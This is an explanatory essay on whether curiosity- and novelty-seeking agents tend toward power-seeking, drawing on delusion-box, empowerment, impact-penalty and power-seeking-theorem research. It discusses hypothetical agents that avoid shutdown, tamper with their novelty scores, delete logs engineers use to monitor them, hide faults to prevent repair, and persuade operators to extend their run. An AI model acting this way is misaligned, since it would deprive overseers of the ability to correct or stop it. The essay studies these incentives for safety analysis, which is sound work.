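An agent might also satisfy its objective by feeding itself false observations. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent can give the box any program, and the program turns the true observation into the one that the agent receives. They considered four idealised agents:

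- The reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. If it expects to average half the maximum without the box, it starts using the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
- The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations, so it makes the box produce the observations that fulfil the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting correctly, so it blocks out the world and shows itself something predictable.
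- The knowledge-seeking agent does not consistently use the box. It wrote the program, so the program's output tells it nothing new, and using the box hides the world it could be learning about.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent now behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, because survival is all it needs to keep its false reward coming. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to preserve its code, since it has to stay intelligent to learn, but survival isn't enough for it because it also needs an environment with something left to learn.

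Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended. The result is less reassuring about power, because an agent that can't fool itself has to get its novelty from the real world, and some of that novelty may be where its access is restricted. The deluded agents need only protection, but that can be dangerous too, since Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Most of their claims rest on informal arguments about agents with unlimited computing power, so they are more useful as a guide to incentives than as predictions about real systems.

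### Exploring until something breaks

A theorem about a closely related class of agents suggests that curiosity need not imply self-preservation, although it seems to if a curious agent must stay intact to keep learning.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied reward-seeking agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard, because nothing better is possible from there. They proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or passes permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their word for no longer being able to cause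 its own destruction.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent keeps coming across a lever, pulls it ten times and then never again. There is a possible environment that behaves exactly like the true one for those ten pulls, but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh. In that environment, the agent would never find this out and would permanently get less reward than it could, which would violate the guarantee. So it has to keep pulling the lever. If each pull has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 pulls is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1%.

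The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to the agent breaking into the laboratory. As long as the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities with some minimum chance of success, it will eventually get in. This holds even if the agent doesn't value the laboratory, because it tries everything. The usual arguments about instrumental goals leave out this route to dangerous conduct.

The agents in the theorem explore to meet a guarantee about reward, so it doesn't show that curiosity itself is self-destructive. Some of them do use curiosity to explore. BayesExp explores in bursts by following the strategy of the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent. Inq explores more the more it expects to learn, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes it as distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness. A pure knowledge-seeker can have a similar guarantee about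 gaining knowledge. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, both the entropy-seeking agent and the 2013 one are asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Because the theorem about destruction concerns reward, it doesn't settle what these agents would do. Orseau and colleagues report that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

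Curiosity gives a planning agent a reason to protect itself, but the reason weakens as the agent runs out of safe things to learn. Suppose that it can learn 100 bits safely, and that pulling a lever would either destroy it, with probability p, or teach it a further 30 bits. If it has to decide about the lever first, pulling is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 130 is more than 100, or p is below about 23%. If only 5 safe bits are left, it should accept any risk below about 86%. If it can delay the decision, it does better to learn everything safe first and then pull the lever at almost any risk, since by then it has nothing else to learn.

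An agent that had made itself impossible to destroy would also count as "incapacitated" under the theorem, even if it were not helpless. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of ability to become unable to bring about its own destruction, since even access to a pen gives a person the means of self-harm. That seems right for most cases, but it is an empirical judgement that the proof does not establish.

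They also give two reasons to think a capable agent needn't explore so recklessly. First, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when it judges that the risk isn't worth it. Second, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It wouldn't enter the laboratory just to see what was there unless its mentor did, although it might still go in to collect a reward it already expected.

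### Cheap novelty from inside

A planner doesn't need the laboratory if it can produce enough novelty by itself. A random number generator is enough for an agent that seeks prediction error or counts exact images, but useless for one that seeks information gain or compression progress.

In the MIRI interview, Orseau made the stronger claim that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. This holds for the idealised agents, which know all the consequences of what they know. A real system doesn't know all these consequences, so it can write a short program without knowing what the program will print until it runs. It can also learn by setting itself mathematics problems and solving them, so it could still learn a great deal on a computer with no access to the outside world.

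Suppose the agent can invent an endless series of puzzles that provide 2 bits of information gain per step. Over H steps the puzzles provide 2H bits, and the laboratory still provides 4(H − 60), so the laboratory is the better choice only for horizons longer than 120 steps, instead of 85. If the puzzles provided 4 bits per step, the laboratory would never be worth opening.

This makes access to the world less valuable, but not necessarily computing power. If a faster machine could invent and solve twice as many puzzles, the throughput argument would apply in full. An agent that gets its novelty from mathematics might have no interest in laboratories but still want electricity to run more computation.

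### Changing the archive or the observer

The other shortcut is to make old outputs count as new. When the bridge program's archive held bridges of 10, 12, 20 and 30 metres, redrawing the 30-metre bridge scored 5. If the program could delete the 30-metre entry, the same drawing would score 14 again.

If novelty is measured by visit counts, an agent that reset its counters each time it finished the puzzle would earn a full point at every step, or 200 points in 200 steps, compared with 154 for the laboratory. An agent rewarded for prediction error could damage its own predictor so that familiar things surprised it again.

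If a compression-progress score counts losses as well as improvements, the agent gains nothing by forgetting the puzzle's rule and rediscovering it, because forgetting it subtracts 70 bits and rediscovering it adds 70. If the designer counts only improvements, the agent can gain 70 bits each time it repeats the cycle.

The idealised knowledge-seeker of 2011 gains nothing from forgetting either, because its utility depends on its full history and wiping its memory rules out no more environments. A real agent might well benefit from forgetting, because it is trained to maximise a novelty score that its later self computes from the damaged memory.

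When a separate observer judges novelty, tampering means changing that observer. Sheth and colleagues write the observer's state as M_t = Obs(A₁, …, A_t), a function of the outputs it has seen. Under this formula, the agent can affect the observer only by producing more outputs. An agent with wider access might also hide earlier outputs, swap the language model that judges it for a less knowledgeable one, or keep its human judges from learning about the field. The learnability condition, which a plain novelty score lacks, rules out some of this because an observer that keeps forgetting doesn't get better at predicting.

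Tampering of this kind is a form of control over others when, without their agreement, it takes away their ability to know, decide or correct something. If the bridge program clears a private cache that nobody else uses, it has a fault but controls no one. If it deletes entries from a log that its engineers use to monitor it, they become less able to correct it. An agent can harmlessly show old drawings to a new audience that has agreed to look, but it does harm if it stops the existing audience from remembering or comparing them. Replacing the language model that acts as judge may not wrong the model, but it overrides the people who chose it.

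Even harmless tampering can later lead an agent to seek control. The agent with the resettable counters doesn't need the laboratory, but its score stays high only until someone notices the fault. If it plans far enough ahead, it has a reason to hide the resets or prevent the repair, much as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent had a reason to protect the code that supplied its false reward.

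## Where novelty and empowerment part ways

The laboratory door led to new results and probably also equipment, so an agent that went through it for the novelty would come out able to do more. Another door might lead to something new but leave the agent able to do less, and there an agent that wanted novelty and an agent that wanted power could choose differently. Empowerment measures an agent's control in bits, which makes the difference easy to calculate.

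### Measuring control in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot, whatever its task. They noticed that sugar around a bacterium, rank among chimpanzees and money in a bank account all bring more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough to measure these options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have different results at different times.

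They therefore treated acting as sending a signal. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A, and then reads its sensors, S. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the actions to the reading:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the sensor reading when the actions are unknown, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains when they are known. The difference is the number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the ways of choosing the actions at random. An agent that can't affect what it senses has zero empowerment.

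In a deterministic world, the actions fully determine the outcome, so the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in n steps. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain this in an introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*. They describe a 10-by-10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but many end in the same square. The agent can reach 11 squares (3.46 bits) from the worst-placed square and 46 (5.52 bits) from the best-placed one.

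Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to a person working alongside a robot, and uses the maximising choice of actions to score the situation, not to predict the person's behaviour. An empowerment maximiser that has found the best square in the maze can stay there. The paper also lets the person react to events along the way, and gives an upper limit of T·log₂|A| bits for T steps with |A| actions available at each. With four actions and ten steps, the limit is 20 bits, however rich the surroundings. To exceed this limit in the same number of steps, an agent needs more actions. Klyubin and colleagues list changing one's own sensors and actuators as a second way to gain empowerment, besides moving somewhere better.

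The measure also depends on what the agent can sense. If it can push a box but can't perceive it, the box adds nothing. If its sensors record its own past actions, every action sequence produces a different reading, and the maze agent has log₂3,125, or 11.6 bits, in every square, dead ends included. It would then have no reason to go anywhere. So empowerment is a good guide to power only when the sensors report on the world and not on the agent's own record. Even then it treats all outcomes alike, and 16 ways of arranging the furniture count for as much as 16 careers. (The measure of power that Alexander Turner and colleagues use averages over how well the agent could achieve many different goals.)

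### The hub and the one-way door

Suppose an agent starts in a hub with 16 states. In one step, it can stay put or move to any other state in the hub. A one-way door leads to a room with two states the agent has never seen. Inside, it can switch between those two states, but it can't return to the hub.

In one step from the hub, the agent can reach 16 states within the hub and two more through the door, so its empowerment is log₂18 ≈ 4.17 bits, compared with log₂16 = 4 bits without the door. Going through the door would reduce its empowerment to log₂2 = 1 bit, because it can reach only two states from the room, so the empowerment maximiser stays in the hub.

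A novelty seeker with 100 steps earns the visit-count score from before, 1/√N for the Nth visit to a state. If it looks only one step ahead and settles ties in the hub's favour, it visits each of the hub's 16 states once. It then goes through the door, because that earns 1 and a second visit to any hub state would earn only 0.71. It spends the remaining 84 steps switching between two states that soon become familiar.

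The room will still be new later, so a far-sighted novelty seeker keeps revisiting the hub until 12 steps are left, then goes through the door.

| Agent | Steps in hub | Steps in room | Novelty score | Empowerment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted novelty seeker | 16 | 84 | 39.2 | 1 bit |
| Far-sighted novelty seeker | 88 | 12 | 62.3 | 1 bit |
| Agent that tours the hub evenly | 100 | 0 | 59.8 | about 4 bits |
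| Empowerment maximiser that stands still | 100 | 0 | 18.6 | about 4 bits |

Both novelty seekers end up with two states available, down from 16 at the hub. Seeking novelty uses up options, and foresight only improves the order in which the agent uses them up. The one-way door doesn't lower the far-sighted agent's score, which would also be 62.3 if it could walk back and forth. But the agent keeps its options only while they are useful to it, and gives them up after 88 steps.

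An empowerment maximiser is closer than a novelty maximiser to the power-seeking AI people fear. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that death or a complete breakdown means zero empowerment, so such an agent aims to preserve itself. Its effect on others depends on the world they share. In work that Salge and colleagues review, one agent could sometimes gain empowerment only at another's expense, while in other settings selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment.

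### Control and chance

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose an agent controls a lamp with an on button and an off button. If the lamp always does what the agent chose, empowerment is one bit. If it does the opposite 11% of the time, about half a bit of uncertainty about the lamp's state remains after each press, so empowerment falls to about half a bit. If the lamp turns on and off at random regardless of which button the agent presses, empowerment is zero.

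| Lamp | Surprise per step | Maximum occupancy per step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Disobeys 11% of the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Flickers at random | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An agent that seeks surprise and already understands the lamps therefore prefers the broken one, while an empowerment maximiser prefers the working one. The screen of random squares is a larger version of the broken lamp and also provides no empowerment.

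The third column needs some explanation. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that several such motives belong to one family. Each seeks entropy, or variety, subject to some constraint, and for empowerment the constraint is that the agent must control the outcomes. The maximum occupancy principle, which other researchers proposed, seems to drop the constraint. At each step it gives the agent

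α·H(action) + β·H(next state | action),

where the first term rewards variety in what the agent does and the second rewards unpredictable results. The table sets both weights to 1 and lets the agent press at random. With β = −1 instead, the three lamps would score 1, 0.5 and 0, the same as empowerment. The sign of one weight decides whether the agent wants chance or control.

Defenders of maximum occupancy describe an agent that survives in order to keep exploring, which reverses the usual view that animals explore in order to survive. The agent avoids death because a dead agent earns nothing, while a living one with four free actions in a predictable world earns 2 bits a step, or 200 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.99.

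Kiefer objects that this depends on modelling death as a state in which nothing varies. Physically, a dying agent breaks down into its surroundings, and entropy rises. If a designer counted that disorder as 3 bits a step, dying would score 300 bits and the agent would prefer it. Kiefer concludes that the principle requires a built-in distinction between the agent and its environment, which brings back a constraint much like controllability. The objection matters for other arguments that a variety seeker will protect itself, because they also depend on the score stopping, or at least falling, when the agent breaks down.

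### When the two agree

Leaving the hub eventually became worthwhile for the agent because its run was short. Under a logarithmic novelty score, an agent that visits N states equally often earns log₂N bits per step, which comes to 4 bits in the hub and 1 bit in the room, the same figures as for empowerment. If the run never ends and the agent barely discounts the future, an agent with this score never leaves the hub.

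Three conditions produce this agreement. The horizon is long, so a brief burst of novelty can't outweigh a permanent loss of variety. Acts within the hub are reversible, so using one option doesn't destroy the others. And every new state requires control, because none occurs by chance. Under these conditions both agents would also want a bigger hub, since doubling the number of states would give each agent one extra bit per step. The claim that novelty seekers want power is most plausible in this case.

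### Hayashi and Takahashi's argument

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim a much closer connection. They hold that curiosity-driven exploration produces power-seeking directly, and not only because power helps the agent obtain rewards. They extend the worry to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity. The derivation has five steps:

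1. Start from AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, and call its optimal policy π*. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future. Call its prediction ζ.
2. Add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions that depends on the ratio of π* to ζ. Averaged over the optimal policy's actions, the log of this ratio is the divergence KL(π*‖ζ), which is zero when the prediction matches the optimal policy.
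3. Write empowerment, I, in terms of how well one could infer a sequence of actions from what happened afterwards. The exact inference is hard to compute, so replace it with an approximation. The result is variational empowerment, V.
4. Identify the exact inference with π* and the approximation with ζ. Then V = I − Σ KL(π*‖ζ), where the sum runs over the steps of the sequence.
5. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises variational empowerment, and that optimal agents therefore seek power.

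The last step doesn't follow. A divergence can't be negative, so V can never exceed I, and the two are equal when the divergence reaches zero. At that point the estimate of empowerment is exact, but empowerment itself need not have grown. In the small room behind the door, I is 1 bit. If the divergence starts at 0.6 bits, V rises from 0.4 to 1 as the agent learns, but the agent is still in a room with two states, and nothing in the equation moves it to the hub.

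Suppose an agent is rewarded for sitting in a cell that has no exit and allows only one action. The optimal policy is to go in and stay, and a learning agent comes to predict this perfectly. The divergence is then zero, as step 5 requires, and so is the agent's empowerment. Catenacci Volpi and Polani treat such conflicts between reward and empowerment as normal. They measure the empowerment that remains when an agent may use only plans with at least a chosen level of expected reward, and they note that committing to a goal may reduce the agent's empowerment. Keeping options open usually reduces reward, though it can help where goals change often and unexpectedly.

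Step 4 is also doubtful. Empowerment uses the distribution of actions that carries the most information, while π* is the policy that earns the most reward. Salge and colleagues stress that an empowerment-driven agent doesn't act according to that distribution, and it has even less to do with how a reward maximiser behaves. If the hub agent gets its reward in state 7, it always chooses state 7, so its actions carry no information, although the hub's empowerment is still 4 bits. Step 3 also infers actions from their results, whereas a policy selects the next action based on the past.

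Curiosity and empowerment do resemble each other, since both can take the form of mutual information. Kiefer shows this for active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions to reduce expected surprise and uncertainty. If the agent has no preferences about outcomes, the theory's central quantity reduces to the information that observations provide about hidden states. Empowerment instead relates observations to the agent's own actions. In a hub that the agent understands completely, information gain is zero but empowerment is 4 bits. An agent watching someone else toss a coin of unknown bias gains information about the bias but has no control over the outcome.

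Hayashi and Takahashi also give an informal example in which an agent chooses between two regions with equal immediate rewards. The first offers many possible actions and partial knowledge, and the second offers fewer actions and less information. An empowerment seeker prefers the first region, which follows from giving the agent empowerment as a motive. The example doesn't test whether curiosity alone would lead the agent there. Testing that would require a choice like the one at the door, between a familiar place with many options and an unfamiliar place with few.

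They report no experiments, and they assume that computing power is unlimited and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Their conclusion about the AI scientist could still be right for the more ordinary reason that better equipment would let it learn more. In that case, power would again be a means to an end, as in the standard argument.

### Six rewards in simulated mazes

Gruaz and colleagues compared these motives by simulating six kinds of agents, which sought surprise, rarely visited states, information gain, empowerment, maximum occupancy, or states hard to reach from most other places. A reward 50 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one.

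Each 100-state maze had four rooms of 16 states, which could have special properties. A sink room had 50 extra one-way entrances, so agents kept ending up there. A source room had 50 extra one-way exits to other parts of the maze, making it the closest thing to a hub. A stochastic room had partly random results, and was the kind that had attracted the surprise seekers. The five classes of maze included a mixed class with one room of each kind and a neutral class with no special rooms. For the main comparison, the agents started with no map and ran for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each class.

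Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on how many states they discovered, how accurate their map became and how evenly they spread their visits. Agents that sought rare states spread their visits most evenly. Agents that sought surprise or information gain generally did best on the other two measures, but the rankings depended on the maze. In mazes where a sink kept pulling agents back, for example, those that sought rare states discovered the maze fastest, because the others tried every action and many actions led into the sink.

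The empowerment seekers did badly everywhere. They had to estimate their empowerment from their own incomplete maps, and in an unexplored state every action seemed equally likely to lead to any of the 100 states. Choosing an action therefore left the uncertainty about the next state unchanged at log₂100, or 6.6 bits, and the estimated empowerment was zero. The agents stayed in places they already knew, usually the sink. In the hub example, such an agent would estimate the unseen room's empowerment at 0 bits instead of 1, and would have even less reason to enter it.

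This test is partly unfair, as Gruaz and colleagues say, because most work on empowerment assumes that the agent already knows how its world behaves. Salge and colleagues had also said that empowerment was meant for finding good places in a known world, not for exploring. When Gruaz and colleagues gave the agents a true map of the mixed mazes, the empowerment seekers went to the source room and spent most of their time there. The agents that sought rare states visited everywhere about equally and did not favour the 16 places in that room, although it was the best-connected in the maze.

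The rewards also differed from moment to moment. Estimated empowerment correlated negatively with all five other rewards along the path of an agent that wandered at random while learning the maze. This is some evidence against treating curiosity and the pursuit of options as the same drive, at least while an agent is still learning. It is weaker evidence about resource acquisition, because the mazes contained no resources or competitors, and the empowerment seekers' reward was calculated only one step ahead from each state.

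Across 135 further variants of the mazes, agents that sought a mixture of rare states and information gain came close to the best performance on all three measures. They were also good at finding rewards the experimenters had placed in the maze. Designers therefore have a practical reason to prefer this mixture. Neither part of it rewards an agent for options it doesn't use.

### Penalising gains in options

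If the danger is that an agent gains too many options, a designer can charge it for them. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals and subtracts from the agent's reward

λ · Σ |V(after the act) − V(after doing nothing)|,

where V is how well the agent could achieve one of those goals, the sum runs over all of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bars make it count losses of ability as well as gains.

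In the hub, suppose each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, worth 1 if the agent can still get there and 0 if it can't. Moving around the hub incurs no penalty, because every state stays within reach. Taking the one-way door puts 16 states out of reach and incurs a penalty of 16λ. Over 100 steps, the door adds only 2.5 points of novelty, so any λ above about 0.16 keeps the far-sighted agent in the hub, whereas a penalty on gains alone wouldn't.

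If a key to a new wing replaces the one-way door, the agent gains 32 more states that it can enter and leave freely. The wing raises the score it can reach over 100 steps from 59.8 to 84.3. Taking the key incurs a penalty of 32λ, so a λ above 0.77 deters the agent from taking it. Over 1,000 steps, the wing adds about 143 points, and λ has to be above 4.5. The penalty applies only when the agent takes the key, because afterwards it would have the key even if it did nothing, but the agent collects novelty from the wing for the rest of the run. A penalty that restrains an agent with a short horizon may therefore fail to restrain one with a longer horizon.

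A penalty that works greatly reduces a novelty seeker's score. Without the wing, the agent loses 29% of its possible score over 100 steps and 38% over 1,000. If only first visits counted, it would lose two thirds and could gain nothing more after 16 steps, so the penalty would, by design, put it in the situation the exhaustion argument describes. The loss could be even larger for an agent that learns. A new skill can make many goals easier to achieve, so a penalty that counted skills as options would discourage some of the most useful discoveries.

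The comparison with doing nothing leaves one loophole. If the engineers decide on their own to open the new wing, the agent would have gained access without acting, so it incurs no penalty for using the wing. If the agent persuades them to open it, the agent should be penalised, provided that the penalty calculation can predict the effect of the conversation.

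## What the power-seeking theorems say about goals defined over outputs

The key to the new wing helped the novelty seeker because the wing held more places to visit. An empowerment maximiser would have taken the key too, as would agents with many other goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in many environments, most goals make it best for an agent to keep its options open.

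The power-seeking theorem covers goals that attach a fixed reward to each state of the world. A novelty objective instead scores a history of outputs, because the same output earns more the first time than the second. The theorem also describes how most goals behave, and novelty is a single goal that may be an exception.

### Counting goals

Suppose an agent makes one irreversible choice: it can switch itself off, or enter a room with two states and settle in either. It cares only about the long run, so only the reward in the state where it settles matters. The off state and the two room states have rewards of 5, 3 and 0, in an unknown order. Being off is best in two of the six possible orders, and the room is best in the other four.

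The general proof follows the same pattern:

1. Take any reward function and list its permutations, which are the functions that give the same rewards to different states.
2. Find a swap of states that places a copy of the smaller set of options inside the larger one. In the example, this swap exchanges the off state with one state in the room.
3. Apply the swap to every reward function on the list that favours the smaller set. Each becomes a different function that favours the larger set, so the functions favouring the smaller set can't be a majority.
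4. If the larger set also contains an extra option that is best for some goal, the larger set wins outright for at least some lists. (A reward function that treats every state alike still produces a tie.)

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. E averages over reward functions, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2 and the room with two states has 2/3. In the earlier one-way door example, the hub has a power of about 0.95 and the room beyond the door has 0.67. The novelty seekers that went through the door therefore gave up power in this sense too.

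For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless run avoids settling in any given state that it could never leave, provided that it could settle in at least two others. Shutdown is often such a state. Turner and colleagues apply this result to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means death. Not going left is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

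The proofs assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and an agent that acts optimally. They also require an environment with the right symmetries, which irregular randomness can break. The tendency to seek power can vanish if the agent cares only about its next step, because an action that leads to one new state is then as likely to be best as any other. The theorem doesn't cover resource acquisition directly, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

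### From states to histories

Turner later showed that the argument doesn't depend on states. It works for agents that choose among finitely many outcomes, give each a numerical value and maximise the expected value. An outcome can then be an observation history, the full sequence of what the agent observes.

In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies": nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees, so only one observation history is possible. If it flips pixel 2 first, it still has 49 free choices among 10,000 pixels, which allow 10¹⁹⁶ histories. Whatever values a goal assigns to the histories, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as flipping pixel 1 under at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permutations of that goal.

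The result doesn't depend on the agent dying. If flipping pixel 1 only limited the agent to two pixels for the rest of the run, it would leave about 560 trillion histories. The odds would still favour pixel 2 by more than 10¹⁸⁰ to one.

The majority is much smaller if only the final image counts. In a version with four pixels, Turner counts about 10²⁹ histories after pixel 2 but only 16 final images, so the guaranteed majority falls to 16 in 17. (The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so it can actually reach only eight of those images on the last step. That makes the majority 8 in 9.)

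The tendency disappears if the goal also covers the agent's own actions. A smaller device shows why. It has two lamps, both off, and a separate button to switch each one. The agent presses a button at each of three steps. If it presses button 1 first, the lamps freeze and a warning light comes on, but the agent can keep pressing buttons.

| What the goal scores | Possible results after button 1 | Possible results after button 2 | Share of permutations that favour button 2 |
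|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The observation history | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The action-observation history | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

(The shares assume that no two results have the same value.)

After button 1, further presses make no visible difference, so they all count as one result under a goal about observations. An action-observation history also records the presses, so they can count as different results under a goal defined over histories. The best possible result might be "press 1, then 2, then 2", which the agent can achieve even with the lamps frozen. Each first press now leads to four possible results. Exchanging the two groups of four turns every goal that favours button 1 into one that favours button 2, and vice versa, so neither button can be favoured by a majority of goals. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for a typical goal of this kind would look like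 random twitching. His argument assumes that nothing happens by chance, and he expected a similar result with chance involved but didn't prove it.

The tie depends on which goals one counts. If an engineer added a display that showed the agent its latest button press, the presses would become part of the observation history. The share for observation histories would then drop from 4/5 to 1/2, although the lamps would freeze exactly as before. The display allows many new goals about pressing buttons, most of which hardly anyone would want to give an agent.

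Counting every permutation equally is also a choice. Simple goals may be more likely in practice, and one way to model this is to halve a goal's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it. If 1,024 swaps turn a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours survival, specifying one of them takes 10 bits. Each new goal could then have 1/1,024 of the original's weight, and all of them together would weigh no more than the original. Goals that favour survival might still carry more weight in total, but the permutation argument wouldn't prove it.

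### Checking the novelty score directly

Even if an overwhelming majority of goals would lead an agent to seek power, maximising novelty could be an exception. Finding out requires calculating how the novelty objective scores each of the agent's options.

Suppose a planner earns one point for each observation it has never made before and has 10 steps left. If its screen freezes, it sees the same image 10 times and scores at most 1. If it keeps running, it can see something new at each step and score up to 10, so it prefers to keep running. It would even spend eight steps preventing the freeze if it saw nothing new during them, because the remaining two could still earn 2 points.

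There are exceptions. With one step left, a new frozen image is worth as much as any other new image. If the archive already contains everything the working screen can show, a new frozen image is worth more. A planner that counts exact images would also score well with a broken screen that shows random static.

Wanting the screen to keep running is different from wanting to control what it shows. The next table compares four situations over 10 steps. The planner can also type one string per step, but the string doesn't appear on its screen.

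| Situation | Observation histories it can choose from | Most new observations | Most new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown: the screen freezes and typing stops | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The screen freezes but typing continues | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The screen plays a fixed film of 10 different images | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The screen shows two lamps that the planner controls | 1,024 | 4 | 10 |

For any goal over observation histories, at least 1,024 in 1,025 of its permutations rank the lamps at least as high as the film. But a planner that counts new observations chooses the film, because two lamps can show only four different pictures. The planner does prefer the lamps to a frozen screen, as most permutations do, because control is then the only source of variety. Its ranking differs from theirs when the world supplies more variety on its own than the planner could create through control.

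If the score counts the planner's own strings, all situations except shutdown are equally good, because nothing on the screen affects which strings the planner can type. The planner needs to keep running, and by the throughput argument it benefits from more computing power, but it needs little control of the outside world.

An agent with goals over the strings it types may still have reason to avoid shutdown, despite the tie for action-observation histories. The tie depends on Turner's dead agent continuing to act, though its actions have no effect, whereas real shutdown would stop the typing. If pressing button 1 made further presses impossible, only one action-observation history would follow it, compared with four after button 2, and the tie would become a 4/5 majority for button 2.

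The outside world still matters indirectly, because people can switch the planner off. Suppose its operators intend to do so after 10 strings, and a persuasive message would lead them to allow 20. The message is a new string, so it adds as much to the score as any other new string would. The planner will send it if it can predict the operators' reaction, but if it predicts only its own strings and the contents of its archive, the score gives it no reason to prefer that message to any other new string.

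These conclusions about novelty come from counting scores in invented cases. No published theorem establishes them, and a different measure of novelty could change them.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorem offers little support for fears of an AI catastrophe. He argues that power can be useful to many agents without many of them pursuing it, and that agents can pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

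The bank example is relevant to systems with mixed values, such as a language model that gets a bonus for novelty but has also learned other values. It is less reassuring about a planner that has only a novelty score, because no other values restrain it. Thorstad's point about degree applies to both kinds of system. The planner in the example would spend eight steps preventing a freeze, which is far from showing that it would take control of anyone.

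Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is the wrong conclusion to prove, a problem he calls premise shifting. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Seeking power in Turner's sense doesn't explain this either, because an agent might want a better position in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. The objection applies fully to novelty. The frozen-screen calculation doesn't include other people, so any conclusion about them needs a further premise, such as that they would otherwise freeze the screen.

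In another objection, Thorstad replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If real agents would do so, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. But a sophisticated agent might notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, the fact that shutdown is a single state is not a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

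Whether a novelty seeker would choose Dreamland depends on how it measures novelty and how many steps it has left. Suppose Dreamland contains 1,000 different pictures of sheep. A planner that counts each different image as new and has 10 steps left can do no better anywhere else. With 5,000 steps left and 4,000 new images available outside, it would do best to collect those first and enter Dreamland for the last 1,000 steps. A planner that treats all sheep as the same would value Dreamland no more than a frozen screen.

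Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by considering permutations of its values. Suppose an agent values being off at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permutations of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values, which rank being off highest. The permutations matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them, and the theorem doesn't model how agents acquire their values. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations in which a crime ranks highest, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

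This is a good objection to any inference from a result about most goals to a claim about novelty. It doesn't affect the frozen-screen calculation, which uses the novelty score directly and needs no permutations. Relabelling the images, for example by swapping every cat picture with a dog picture, wouldn't change the number of new images.

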